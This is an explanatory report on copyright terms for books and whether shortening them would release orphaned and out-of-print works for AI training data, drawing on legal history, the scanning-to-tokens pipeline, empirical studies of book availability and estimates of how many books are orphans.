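# Shorter copyright terms for books as a remedy for orphaned and out-of-print works in AI training

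## How copyright in a book ends, and how a book becomes training data

Copyright gives the owner of a book, at first usually its author, the sole right to copy and distribute the text. This right lasts for a limited period called the copyright term. When the term ends, the book enters the public domain, and anyone may reprint it, scan it or put it online without asking. Most countries now set the term at the author's life plus 50 or 70 years, far longer than most books stay on sale.

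That gap has become a concern for developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model learns from very large quantities of text, and books offer long, edited text that most web pages do not. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of books Google has scanned at 40 million, many of them from library shelves. It adds that most books are still in copyright, and that most in-copyright books are out of print, meaning nobody sells them new in any edition. The holders of book scans therefore cannot simply publish a great many of them.

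One proposed remedy is to shorten the term. The argument for it is a chain of four claims:

1. Copyright in a book usually outlasts its sales by decades.
2. During those decades the book goes out of print, or its owner becomes impossible to trace, or both.
3. As long as the copyright lasts, nobody can freely share a scan of the book without the owner's permission, which for such books is hard or impossible to get.
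4. A shorter term would end the copyright and so free the scan.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. A company may be able to train on a book it has bought without sharing the scan, in which case restrictions on sharing have little effect on that company and mostly affect people who rely on open datasets. A shorter term that covered only future books would release nothing for decades. A book can also be out of copyright while its scan remains on a library's server, unavailable to the public.

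### How the US term grew from 14 years to 95

The first US copyright statute, passed in 1790, protected a book for 14 years, and an author still alive at the end of that term could renew for another 14. Congress extended the first term to 28 years in 1831 and the renewal term to 28 years in 1909. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Under all three statutes, the term ran from publication, and the owner had to file a renewal to get the full term.

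The Copyright Act of 1976, in force from 1978, changed the term for new works by named authors to the author's life plus 50 years, in line with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Published books still in copyright got up to 75 years from publication. In 1998 the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act added 20 years to both terms, making them life plus 70 years and up to 95 years from publication.

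Each time, Congress gave the longer term to existing copyrights as well as new ones. From 1962 it also passed nine stopgap acts that kept old, renewed copyrights alive until the 1976 Act extended them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* gives the example of a work from October 1907 whose owner renewed the copyright in 1935. That copyright would have ended in October 1963, but the extensions kept it in force until the end of 1982.

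The plaintiffs in *Eldred* built products and services on public domain works. They accepted life plus 70 years for new books and objected only to the extra years for old ones, arguing that the Constitution does not let a copyright last longer than the term in force when it begins. The Court disagreed because Congress had always treated old and new copyrights alike. A congressman had justified this in 1831 by saying that an author who sold a work last week should not be worse off than one who sells the day after the act passes. The same reasoning would favour applying a shorter term to old books too, but the Court was ruling only on extensions.

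The Court also accepted two practical reasons for the 1998 Act. In 1993 the EU had told its members to adopt a term of life plus 70 years and to deny the longer term to works from countries with shorter ones, so American authors stood to lose up to 20 years of protection in Europe. Congress had also accepted projections that longer copyrights would encourage owners to restore and reissue old works, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that long terms keep books out of circulation.

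The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) generally protects a book for the author's life plus 70 years, counted from the 1 January after the author's death, regardless of when the book was published. This is longer than the Berne Convention's minimum of 50 years after death because, according to the recitals, that minimum was meant to provide for two generations of descendants, and Europeans now live too long for 50 years to do that.

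In the US, books published in 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2026* lists William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* and Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* among them. Books from 1931 will follow on 1 January 2027. A US book published as late as 1963 is already in the public domain if its owner failed to renew the copyright, but Tarkowski and colleagues point out that renewal data is not easy to access.

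### One novel under different terms

Take a novel that an American author published in the US in 1970, and suppose that the author died in 1990.

| Rule | Length of the term | Copyright in the novel ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1790 Act | 14 years, plus 14 with renewal | 1984, or 1998 with renewal |
| 1831 Act | 28 years, plus 14 with renewal | 1998, or 2012 with renewal |
| 1909 Act | 28 years, plus 28 with renewal | 1998, or 2026 with renewal |
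| 1976 Act as first passed | 28 years, plus 47 with renewal | end of 1998, or end of 2045 with renewal |
| Present US law | 28 years plus 67, no filing needed | end of 2065 |
| Life plus 70 | 70 years after the year of death | end of 2060 |

Under the 1909 Act, which was in force when the novel came out, its author could expect at most 56 years of copyright. The current expiry date of 2065 comes from three later statutes. The 1976 Act lengthened the second term. A 1992 amendment made renewal automatic for books from 1964 to 1977, so this novel's copyright no longer depended on a renewal filing in 1998. The 1998 Act then extended the second term to 67 years. The author died before Congress passed the last two. If Congress had kept the 1909 terms, every book published in the US before 1970 would now be in the public domain, even if its owner had renewed the copyright.

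A life-plus-70 rule gives this novel 90 years of copyright from publication, slightly less than it has now. The length depends heavily on when the author dies. If the author had lived until 2020, the same book would stay in copyright until the end of 2090, for a total of 120 years. US law counts from publication for books that came out before 1978 and from the author's death for most later ones, so an author's later book can enter the public domain before an earlier one. If the author who died in 1990 had published a second novel in 1980, it would enter the public domain five years before the first.

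If a copyright term runs from publication, anyone can work out when it ends from the title page. A term that runs from the author's death requires a date of death, which may be hard to find for obscure authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* reprints a US statutory provision that partly addresses this problem. Once 95 years have passed since publication, a user can ask the Office for a certified report on its records. If the records contain no sign that the author is alive or died less than 70 years ago, the user may presume that the copyright has ended, and relying on that presumption in good faith is a complete defence.

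The American novel would enter the public domain in the EU at the end of 2060, because the directive caps protection at life plus 70 years even where the home country gives more. If a book comes from outside the EU and its author was not an EU national, EU protection ends when protection in the home country does, if that is sooner. A cut in the US term would therefore also shorten EU protection for many American books, although member states that already granted longer protection in 1993 could keep it.

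### Out of print and orphaned

Whether a book is out of print depends on the market, not on what happens when somebody looks for its owner, which is the test for an orphan work. The case for shorter terms usually brings up the two categories together. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015) uses "orphan work" for a work whose owner a good-faith user cannot readily identify or locate when the law requires permission. The European Union's *Orphan works* article requires more proof, in the form of a diligent search that somebody has made and recorded. A book whose owner vanished long ago is therefore not yet an orphan in EU law if nobody has searched for the owner.

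The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) uses the related term "out-of-commerce work" when one can presume in good faith, after a reasonable effort to check, that the whole work is unavailable through customary channels of commerce. The owner of such a work may be well known. The invented examples below show how the two conditions can combine.

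| | Owner known and reachable | Owner unknown or untraceable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **In print** | A novel on sale from the publisher that holds the rights | A book that a reprint firm sells under an old licence, though nobody can now find the heirs who own the copyright |
| **Out of print** | The 1970 novel, if the author's daughter owns the rights and answers letters | The 1970 novel, if the publisher has closed and the author left no known heirs |

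When the owner can be found, as the daughter can, the obstacle is the cost of asking permission. One letter costs little, but a library with a million scans would have to send a great many. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that for projects of that size, the expense of individual permissions would often exceed the value of the use, even if every owner could be found. When the heirs are missing, there is nobody to pay for permission. Anyone who uses the book anyway works under what the Office called a "legal cloud", because an owner may turn up later and sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees.

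Licensing schemes and search rules have to treat these cases differently, but a shorter term treats them all the same. Its advantage is that people can use an orphaned book without searching for its owner, or the daughter's novel without anyone having to write to her. Its drawback is that it also ends the copyright in old books that are still selling and whose owners anyone can reach by email.

### From paper to tokens

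A printed book must be converted several times before a model can learn from it, and most of these conversions create another copy. Google, for example, began scanning Harvard Library's collection in 2006, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team retrieved the files from Google and turned them into a dataset.

Turning a book into training data starts with getting a copy. Google's system listed 1,075,899 Harvard volumes, and the team could retrieve 1,004,977 of them, which took at least 15 days. A developer without a library partner can buy books instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought books in bulk, mostly used copies, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of a lawsuit that authors brought against the company.

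Scanning then produces the first new copy, a set of page images. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* reports that Anthropic used destructive scanning, having the bindings stripped and the pages cut and digitised, then discarding the paper. Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate of $400 million for scanning Google's first 25 million or so books, or about $16 each.

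Character-recognition software turns the images into text, which is a second copy. Harvard's came to 394 million pages. This raw text contains many leftovers from the printed page, so it is then cleaned, which produces a third copy. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) first removed pages that had been scanned twice. They separated the front and back matter, such as title pages and indexes, from the main text. Then they rejoined words hyphenated across lines and deleted running headers, footers and page numbers. Where they could, they labelled material instead of deleting it, so developers can still use the indexes if they want them. Cleaning reduced the text from 242 billion to 217 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.

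Libraries also own multiple copies of the same text. To find repeats, Cargnelutti and colleagues computed a short fingerprint of each volume from overlapping strings of seven characters and grouped the volumes whose fingerprints matched. They excluded matches in different languages and matches whose lengths differed by 15% or more. That left 41,366 likely surplus copies, or 3.84% of the collection. In a hand check of 100 groups, 97% were correct. The method counts different editions with nearly identical text as repeats. The team listed the repeats but left them in the dataset, so a count of its volumes overstates the number of distinct books.

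Last, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The average Harvard volume comes to about 231,000 tokens with the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 290,000 with the one for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, so token counts from different projects are not directly comparable. Before training, developers cut books into long chunks and shuffle them. In an example from Tarkowski and colleagues, a 900-page book becomes around 50 chunks, and a passage from chapter 9 may come before the opening of chapter 1.

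Each of these copies matters under copyright law. According to Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Office found that building a training dataset from copyrighted works involves several acts that could infringe copyright, and that loading the dataset onto fast storage for training adds another. According to the law firm Finnegan, the judge in the Anthropic case identified a cleaned copy and a tokenized copy, which the company copied repeatedly during training. For the purposes of his ruling, he also assumed that each finished model retained a compressed copy.

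All of these copies can stay inside one organisation. An open dataset requires the holder to publish the images or text for others to download. The distinction matters in the US, where the judge in the Anthropic case held that turning purchased print books into digital files was fair use, the rule that excuses some copying without permission. Anthropic had kept those files for itself.

Harvard's team analysed the whole collection but published only the 983,004 volumes listed as public domain in the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that research libraries share. The team withheld about 6 billion of the collection's 248 billion tokens, though people at Harvard are to have access to them. The withheld share is small because Harvard's scans are mostly old, with some 60% of the volumes dating from 1820 to 1920. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how much in-copyright text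 other libraries hold. Even for the public domain volumes, users at launch had to accept a noncommercial licence and give contact details, and the team postponed releasing the page images.

Even so, other groups have since trained models on the text without scanning any of the books. Lowry-Duda and colleagues report that 97.7% of the 54-billion-token corpus for TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913, came from the Harvard books. The 260-billion-token corpus for another model, talkie-1930, also includes them and stops at the end of 1930, as the US public domain currently does.

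## Why books still under copyright stay out of print

Much of the cost of a new edition of an old book comes before the first sale. The publisher has to find the text, turn it into files that a printer can use, design a cover and list the book with shops. In Nagaraj and Reimers's (2023) *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, a publisher brings out a book if it expects to earn more than the fixed costs of finding and publishing it. Many old books don't meet this condition. If the copyright owner decides not to publish, nobody else can do so without permission until the term ends.

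Suppose the author's daughter owns the copyright to the 1970 novel from the previous section, and a new edition would sell 80 copies. Each copy would earn the publisher $15 after printing costs, for a total of $1,200. The costs in this table are invented.

| Publisher | Cost before the first sale | Copies needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established publisher, conventional edition | $3,000 | 200 |
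| Small reprint firm that needs the daughter's permission | $300, plus $1,000 to trace her and agree a contract | 87 |
| Small reprint firm after the copyright has ended | $300 | 20 |

If the novel is expected to sell 80 copies, it is reprinted only after the copyright ends. Before then, the cost of getting permission is enough to stop the reprint firm, even if the daughter asks for no royalty. Copyright law lets her pay for a cheap reprint herself, but she has to think of it, and only she can act on the idea. Once the term ends, any firm that thinks the book might sell can reprint it.

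Some also argue that copyright keeps old books available. In 1995 Jack Valenti, then head of the Motion Picture Association of America, told a Senate committee that "a public domain work is an orphan", because nobody is responsible for it. Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, quotes the remark. *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* (Liebowitz 2023) gives an economic version of the argument, in which a publisher may not promote a public domain book because it would have to share the resulting sales with rivals who paid for none of the promotion. Both arguments are plausible and probably apply to different books, since promotion matters for a famous novel but the question for an obscure one is whether anybody prints it at all.

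### Heald's count of old books on Amazon

In his draft *How Copyright Makes Books and Music Disappear* (2013), Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, measured which books a shopper could buy new. He used a program that generated random ISBNs, the numbers that identify individual editions, and looked them up in Amazon's fiction categories. Only about one in a hundred matched a new book sold by Amazon itself, so finding 7,000 took several weeks.

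Heald then dated each book's first publication by the earliest edition in the Library of Congress catalogue. This gave him dates for 2,317 books in the draft and 2,266 in the final version, *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared* (2014). Amazon's categories were imprecise. Only about 51% of the dated books in the draft were actually fiction, and 43% were non-fiction such as literary history and theology. The library may also hold only a later edition of some old books, which makes them look newer than they are, so the results probably understate the share of old books.

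Books first published before 1923, which were then in the public domain, made up 72% of the editions in Heald's final sample. Heald's draft had more than three times as many books from the 1850s as from the 1950s. The counts fell steeply within a few years of publication, stayed low for most of the twentieth century, and rose again for books from before 1923. If age were all that mattered, they should have fallen steadily for older books.

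However, a random ISBN is much more likely to belong to a book with many editions, such as *Paradise Lost*, which had 401. Rebecca Rosen's *The Hole in Our Collective Memory* (2013), an Atlantic article on the draft, explains how Heald corrected for this. His public domain titles had a median of four editions, so he divided their count by four, and the dip remained. He also allowed for publishers issuing far more books now than they used to. WorldCat, a combined catalogue of 72,000 libraries, listed about eight times as many books from the 1980s as from the 1880s, yet Amazon sold roughly equal numbers of titles from the two decades. A given book from the 1880s was therefore about eight times as likely to be for sale as one from the 1980s.

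The size of that advantage depends on whether the divisor is the median or the mean number of editions. A few classics have hundreds of editions, which raises the mean to 16, and statisticians had advised Heald to use the median. Dividing by the mean would shrink the eightfold advantage to about twofold, still in favor of books a century older.

Publishers drop most books soon after publication for commercial reasons, and would do so under almost any copyright term, so copyright explains little of the steep early fall in availability. Its effect comes later, when it keeps other publishers from trying to reissue those books. Heald changed "makes" in his draft title to "keeps" in the final one, which fits his evidence better.

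The copyright commentator David Newhoff, in *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright*, objects that the 1980s may simply have produced more throwaway books, such as romances and diet guides, than the 1880s did. He points out that availability was even lower for the 1980s than for other decades under copyright, which a constant legal rule cannot explain. This is a fair criticism of comparisons across a century, but it has much less force against Heald's (2007) earlier comparison of bestsellers from neighbouring decades. By 2006, 98% of the public domain bestsellers in his sample were in print, against 74% of the copyrighted ones, although the copyrighted books were on average ten years younger. Neither group led consistently between 1988 and 2001, and the public domain books pulled ahead only after that, about when digital printing was making small editions cheap. This is roughly what the fixed-cost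 account predicts, since cheap printing helps most when anyone may print the book.

Dividing books at 1923 also groups the many US books from 1923 to 1963 whose copyrights were not renewed with those still under copyright. According to Techdirt's *Why The 'Missing 20th Century' Of Books Is Even Worse*, reprint firms did not publish the unrenewed books because checking the records was slow and expensive. Some of the dip therefore comes from uncertainty about copyright, and a shorter term with a clear cut-off date would remove that uncertainty as well.

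### Whether anybody wants the missing books

A book being out of print matters little to readers if nobody would have bought it. In a companion study, *The Demand for Out-of-Print Works and Their (Un)Availability in Alternative Markets* (2014), Heald sampled the first book reviewed in the first New York Times Book Review of each month from 1930 to 2009. Of these 950 books, 292 (31%) were out of print. A major newspaper had chosen to review these books, so the share for ordinary books is presumably higher.

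Heald then counted used copies of the 292 titles on Amazon and AbeBooks, a marketplace for second-hand books. Titles from the 1930s, 1940s and 1960s averaged about 30 copies each, enough for one class of students. Those from the 1950s averaged 74, and averages for the four decades beginning with the 1970s ranged from 136 to 190. In his Amazon paper, Heald also examined ebooks and the Chicago Public Library's collection. He concluded that no alternative market for out-of-print books had yet developed.

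Second-hand dealers carried relatively more books from the missing decades than Amazon did, and Heald took this as a sign of demand. Newhoff replies that a dealer's stock doesn't show what sells. He is right that it is weak evidence, because a large stock of used copies could even mean that few people want them.

Reader demand mostly doesn't matter for AI training, though. A book that nobody would pay to read may still contain text worth training on, and a company that buys used books to scan, as Anthropic did, needs only one copy of each.

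### Reprints that nobody buys

Many public domain reprints are printed on demand, meaning that a firm prints a copy only when somebody orders one. This costs more per copy than conventional printing but needs almost no upfront investment, so a firm can list enormous numbers of books. Liebowitz cites BiblioBazaar, which produced 272,930 titles in 2009, nearly as many as all traditional publishers combined. The president of its parent company, BiblioLife, explained that to "produce" a title meant to create a cover file, a file of the pages and a catalogue entry.

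Liebowitz looked up editions of old bestsellers in Books in Print, the trade directory Heald used for his bestseller study, and calls many of them phantom editions. Of 774 listed editions, 480 sold no copies in 2004, and 311 sold none in 13 years. One firm, Kessinger, accounted for 310 of the editions, none of which sold a copy in 2004.

Comparing sales instead of listings reversed the result. The sales data came from BookScan, which records US sales of new printed books, and covered 2004 to 2016. By then, books from before 1923 were out of copyright, while slightly newer ones were still protected because of the 1998 extension. The copyrighted bestsellers sold almost four times as many copies as those out of copyright, and were slightly more likely to sell at all. They also cost more, on average by about as much as a typical author's royalty. The later journal version, *Have We Misunderstood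 Copyright?*, finds that copyright increases the number of old titles being sold, and suggests exploring renewal systems that would let owners choose longer protection.

This is good evidence that listings exaggerate how much the public domain does for the book trade, but much weaker evidence about out-of-print books in general, because every title in the sample was once a bestseller, the kind of book an owner might still promote. Even an edition with no sales made the book available to anyone who wanted to order it. BookScan also leaves out free digital copies, which are legal only for the public domain titles and may have replaced some of their sales.

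Economists also disagree about copyright's net effect on society. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, found that copyright significantly limits the availability of old books. She calculated that the 1998 extension cost readers much more than it gained for owners, leaving aside any effect on new writing. *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment* argues that her data undercounted sales of the leading titles and overstated free downloads. It reruns her model with different data and finds that copyright is beneficial. A welfare estimate that reverses when someone corrects the sales of a few leading titles is weak evidence for either side. It is also of little use for judging the obscure books that matter here, which hardly sell under any rule.

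### What ebooks have changed

Ebooks might have brought out-of-print books back without any change in the law, because they need no printing or storage, but Heald's demand study found that copyright owners rarely used them this way. By 2014, 94% of 165 public-domain bestsellers from 1913 to 1922 were available as ebooks, up from 48% in 2006. The figure was 27% for 167 bestsellers from 1923 to 1932 that were still under copyright. Only one of those 45 copyrighted ebooks was of a book that was out of print on paper.

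A later study by Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean (2019) controlled better for other market differences. It compared ebooks offered to public libraries in Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Canada, where copyright terms differed enough that the same title could be under copyright in one country and in the public domain in another. Titles were less available and much more expensive where they were under copyright. Differences between decades of publishing, Newhoff's main objection to the Amazon count, cannot easily explain this result. Competition also did not seem to deter commercial publishers from investing in older works, which counts against the argument that publishers need exclusive rights to promote a book.

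Some books become available again when the rights belong to someone who wants to publish them. Heald (2017) found that independent publishers reissued many older works as ebooks after the US court ruling in *Random House v. Rosetta Books*, which in effect returned ebook rights to authors. So books stay out of print partly because of who holds the rights, which is the idea behind reversion.

Entering the public domain does not by itself keep a book in print either. In a more recent study of two small markets, Finland and Sweden, Heald found that public domain books in Sweden were no more likely to be in print than copyrighted ones. He checked titles that Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of public domain texts, offers free. Of 100 English titles, 93% were on sale on Amazon as a printed book or an ebook. Of 109 Swedish titles, only 21% were on sale in print and 16% as ebooks at the leading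 Swedish bookseller. Heald explains that small publishers could not use Amazon's self-publishing service to reach Swedish customers, and that Google had not scanned any major library in Sweden or Finland, so there was no large stock of free files to print from.

Heald took his original Amazon sample more than 13 years ago. US books published from 1923 to 1930 have since entered the public domain, and repeating the sampling could show whether they have come back into print.

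### German science books in wartime America

Most of these comparisons, though not the one between countries, compare books under copyright with different books out of copyright, which also differ in other ways, especially age. During the Second World War, the law changed for particular books while the books themselves stayed the same. In 1942 the US government began seizing German-owned copyrights, and under the Book Republication Program it let American publishers bid for licences to reprint German books. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, tracked 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics.

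The publishers copied the German text exactly, since most American scientists could read it. Each licence lasted only six months, so a publisher that charged too much risked losing the book to a competitor. Prices fell by 25% on average. NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018) gives the extreme case of Beilstein, the standard handbook of organic chemistry, which dropped from $2,000 to $400 a set.

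Biasi and Moser measured the effect on research by counting citations from 1920 to 1970. They compared citations by authors writing in English, who could buy the cheap reprints, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. Because science in English also grew after the war for many other reasons, they added a second comparison with Swiss books in the same fields. Switzerland was neutral, and its publishers kept their US copyrights. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that the programme raised English-language citations to the reprinted books by 67%.

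The reprints seem to have had their effect through libraries. By 1956 rich and poor libraries alike held the reprinted books, while the Swiss ones remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists within 25 miles of a library that had a reprint. Mathematicians gained more than chemists, possibly because chemists need a laboratory as well as the book. Patents drawing on the reprinted books rose by 15%. The published version, Biasi and Moser (2021), keeps the main conclusion that cheaper access let scientists at less wealthy institutions build on existing work.

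This is about the cleanest evidence on access that the subject offers, but the books were very different from forgotten novels. They were five years old on average in 1944, leading researchers already wanted them, and the obstacle was the price. The copyrights also stayed in force, and the licensed publishers paid royalties to the US government. The programme removed the owner's power to refuse, and a compulsory licence could do the same without changing the copyright term.

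### What Google's scans did for printed books

Copyright owners have long feared that free scans would destroy sales of printed books. Nagaraj and Reimers tested this on the Harvard books that Google scanned between 2005 and 2009. Harvard let Google scan only public domain works, and Google worked roughly shelf by shelf, so when a book was scanned depended mainly on where it was shelved. Google then put the full text online, usually within weeks.

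They compared how each book's sales changed after Google scanned it with how sales changed over the same years for books Google had not scanned, or had not yet scanned. They also allowed for trends in each part of the library. The sales data covered 9,204 English-language titles, of which Google scanned 3,267. Scanning raised sales by 4.8%. It raised the chance that a title sold at least one copy in a year by 7.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly half. When they checked the result using only pairs of scanned and unscanned books that stood side by side on the shelf, the estimated rise in sales was slightly larger.

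Books that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in the two years before Google's scanning project began sold over 30% more after they were scanned. Those that had sold more than 500 showed no significant change. In-copyright books that Google never scanned also sold about 11% more if it had scanned another title by the same author, presumably because readers discovered the author online. But loans at Harvard's own libraries fell by about 5%. People there could already find the books through the catalogue and the librarians, so the scans mostly saved them a trip to the library.

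Scanning also led publishers to bring out about two more new editions per book each year, nearly all of them from small independent firms. New editions accounted for about half of the rise in sales. A scan lowers the fixed cost in the table above, because a firm can find the book by searching and read it before deciding whether to reprint it. These books were already in the public domain, but many had sold nothing for years, so the legal right to reprint them had not been enough.

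Nagaraj and Reimers calculate that a scan costing about $16 would earn publishers about $3,750 per book. That figure is too high for the typical book because it applies a 5% gain to average sales of about 5,000 copies over nine years. A few very popular titles raise that average, and the study found no gain for popular titles. About 92% of the sample had sold nothing in the two years before scanning started. Nagaraj and Reimers also note that their estimates for new editions are likely to be an upper bound for other books, since nobody needs a licence to reprint a public domain work.

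### Why a reprint is no substitute for a shareable scan

All these counts of availability concern copies that a reader can buy or borrow. Somebody building an open dataset needs a file that others may copy, and books that readers can get are often not available in that form. Heald's 2014 list of books without an ebook included Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, but as Newhoff points out, anyone could buy it on paper, borrow it from a library or listen to the audiobook. Newhoff also describes how Michael Avallone's son, after his father's death, reissued as ebooks a series of detective novels that Avallone wrote between 1953 and 1988. Readers can get those books again, but nobody may put them in an open dataset without the family's consent.

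Anyone who buys a public domain reprint is free to scan the old text and share it, but the reprint firm has no duty to release its own files. The firm will often have started from a scan that Google or a volunteer project had already made, in which case the reprint adds nothing to what a dataset could contain. A library can also hold a good scan of a book that no firm will ever find worth reprinting, and ending the copyright would allow the library to publish that scan.

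## How books lose a traceable owner, and what renewal used to do

A library that wants to publish its scan of an in-copyright book needs the owner's permission, but no complete public record shows who the owner is. Between 1999 and 2004, librarians at Carnegie Mellon University tried to find the owners of several hundred books and get permission to put the books online for free. *Acquiring Copyright Permission to Digitize and Provide Open Access to Books* (Troll Covey, 2005) describes how often they failed and why.

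### How the trail goes cold

Copyright now begins as soon as an author sets a text down. The author doesn't have to register it, so a book can stay under copyright for a century without its owner's name appearing in a government record. In the US, the 1909 Act required publishers to print a copyright notice in each book and register it promptly, in addition to the later renewal filing. The 1976 Act ended renewal for new books and made registration optional, and Congress dropped the notice requirement in the late 1980s. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2006, Jule Sigall of the U.S. Copyright Office said these changes had made the orphan problem worse. Would-be users must now generally assume that a work is under copyright, and often can't check this in the Office's records.

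The name printed in the book also goes out of date as publishers merge, move or close. Some return the rights to the author, and a bankrupt firm may abandon its copyrights or sell them to pay creditors. For their first study, the Carnegie Mellon librarians used a random sample of 277 in-copyright titles from their own catalogue, issued by 209 publishers. They could not locate 21% of the publishers. Many letters came back marked "Address unknown". Other publishers replied that they no longer owned the book and named another firm, usually without an address, so the librarians had to search for that firm too.

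Publishers of older books were harder to find. The librarians failed to trace the publishers of most of the sampled books from the 1920s, almost half of those from the 1940s, and more than a third of those from the 1950s and 1960s. They failed with few books from 1980 or later. These shares are rough because the sample included very few titles from some decades, but they suggest that many publishers become untraceable within 30 to 40 years of publication, when a US copyright typically has more than half a century left.

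A publisher that still exists may not know what it owns. Carnegie Mellon's third and largest study sought permissions for the Million Book Project, an international effort to put a million books online. CLIR's *Acquiring Copyright Permission to Digitize for Open Access* (2005), a summary by the library organisation that published Troll Covey's findings, reports that the most common explanation from publishers who declined was that they had no staff to check their paper files title by title. In the first study, the librarians mistakenly asked for permission to use four public-domain books, and one publisher refused permission for three of them.

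Even a complete file may not show who can approve a digital copy. The contract for the 1970 novel from the earlier examples probably gave the publisher the right to print and sell it as a book, and did not mention digital copies because nobody sold them. The *Rosetta Books* ruling in effect returned ebook rights to authors, so the publisher of such a novel may have no power to approve an online scan. If the author and publisher have both lost the contract, neither can show who has that power.

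Once the rights have returned to the author, a searcher may have to trace a family instead of a company. In the second Carnegie Mellon study, which covered a collection of fine and rare books, a researcher noticed that one author had taught at City College in New York. A librarian there helped her find the author's daughter, who provided the address of her mother, the current owner, and the mother gave permission. Some books also have several contributors to trace. One edition of *The Journal of Christopher Columbus* had a translator, a second person who revised and annotated the text, and a third who wrote the appendix. The librarians tried to reach every contributor whenever the rights had left the publisher. Inheritance can add more owners. If the author of the 1970 novel left everything to three children, each would own a share of the copyright, perhaps without ever having thought about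 it.

Finding the heir doesn't guarantee permission. One author's son said he would agree if the university included his father's notes and updated introduction, but he refused after the university accepted. When the librarians found no owner, the university's lawyers had them treat that as a refusal, so the book stayed offline.

### How many books are orphans

Few people pay to search for an owner they don't expect to find, so every estimate of the number of orphans extrapolates from a small number of searches or relies on librarians' judgement. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2006 study drew on more than 850 public comments and did not produce a count. About half of the comments described a real orphan, while about 40% identified no case of an untraceable owner. The comments are evidence that the problem exists, but they came from people with something to complain about, so we can't use them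 to estimate what share of books are orphans.

Wilkin (2011), in *Bibliographic Indeterminacy and the Scale of Problems and Opportunities*, made the most explicit estimate of how many books are orphans. He started from the roughly 5 million volumes that HathiTrust held in October 2010, which resembled the holdings of large research libraries. He sorted them by date and by whether they came from the US. He then assigned each group a share in the public domain and a share whose owners a library could reach, and counted the rest as orphans.

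| Date of publication | In the public domain | Owner reachable | Orphans in the group | Orphans as a share of the whole collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1923–1963 | 55% of US books, 20% of foreign books | 10% | 35% of US books, 70% of foreign books | 12.6% |
| 1964–1977 | 20% of US books, almost no foreign books | 20% | 60% of US books, 80% of foreign books | 13.6% |
| 1978 onwards | Almost none | 40% | 60% | 23.8% |

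The total is 50%, or about 2.5 million volumes, of which Wilkin thought more than 800,000 came from the US. Only the 55% in the first row is based on a large number of checked books. Wilkin drew the contact rates loosely from Carnegie Mellon's experience and called the 20% for older foreign books "a wild guess".

Nearly half of Wilkin's orphans date from 1978 or later, where the evidence is weakest. If a library could reach 80% of the owners of those books instead of 40%, his method would put orphans at about 34% of the collection rather than 50%. Carnegie Mellon found most publishers of recent books, but many never answered, and Wilkin counts those books as orphans too by assuming a low contact rate. The Copyright Office does not count them as orphans. Sigall told the Senate that an owner has the right to ignore a request, and that a book stops being an orphan once somebody has located its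 owner. Wilkin also notes that an owner who doesn't reply may still exist. His 50% is therefore probably too high for orphans in the legal sense. It is closer to the share of books that a library could not clear by writing letters, which matters more to somebody building an open dataset.

In its 2015 report, the U.S. Copyright Office gave orphan rates of 17% to 25% for published works and up to 70% for some special collections, and mentioned Wilkin's figure only in a note. The 25% figure matches a 2009 estimate by Michael Cairns, who put the number of orphans at 580,388, or up to a quarter of the books Google had scanned by then. Cairns relied heavily on the book trade's publishing statistics. Wilkin objects that libraries hold many works missing from such statistics, like reports and small scholarly series, and that these are especially likely to be orphans.

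European figures are similar, though most come from institutions assessing their own collections. In a British government consultation of 2011–2012, the National Library of Scotland put orphans at around 25% of 1.5 million books, and the Natural History Museum in London put them at 20% of a million. A 2010 assessment by Anna Vuopala estimated nearly three million orphan books in the EU. All these numbers are uncertain. A 2009 British study counted about 13 million orphan works of all kinds in the UK but acknowledged that there might be 50 million.

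The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told the Copyright Office that the problem "appears to be vastly overstated" for books. Carnegie Mellon's second study gives this claim some support. The librarians used a dedicated researcher, telephone calls and registries of authors' estates. They failed to find almost a third of the owners, but those owners held only 13% of the in-copyright titles. A more thorough search finds more owners, but it costs money.

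### What a search costs

Cornell University's library tried to clear 343 in-copyright, out-of-print books for digitisation. It spent more than $50,000 on staff time, or about $146 per title, but failed to identify or locate the owners of 198 of the books (58%). Assuming staff time cost $30 an hour, each title took about five hours.

Carnegie Mellon's first study was cheaper per title but less thorough. Its staff sent 524 letters over two years. Troll Covey conservatively estimates the labour cost, excluding her own time, at $13,000, or about $47 for each of the 277 titles. The staff got permission for only about a quarter of the titles, so each permission cost roughly $200. In the second study the cost fell to $78 per title cleared, according to Open Access News (2005). By then the librarians listed all of a publisher's titles in one letter and followed up by phone or email.

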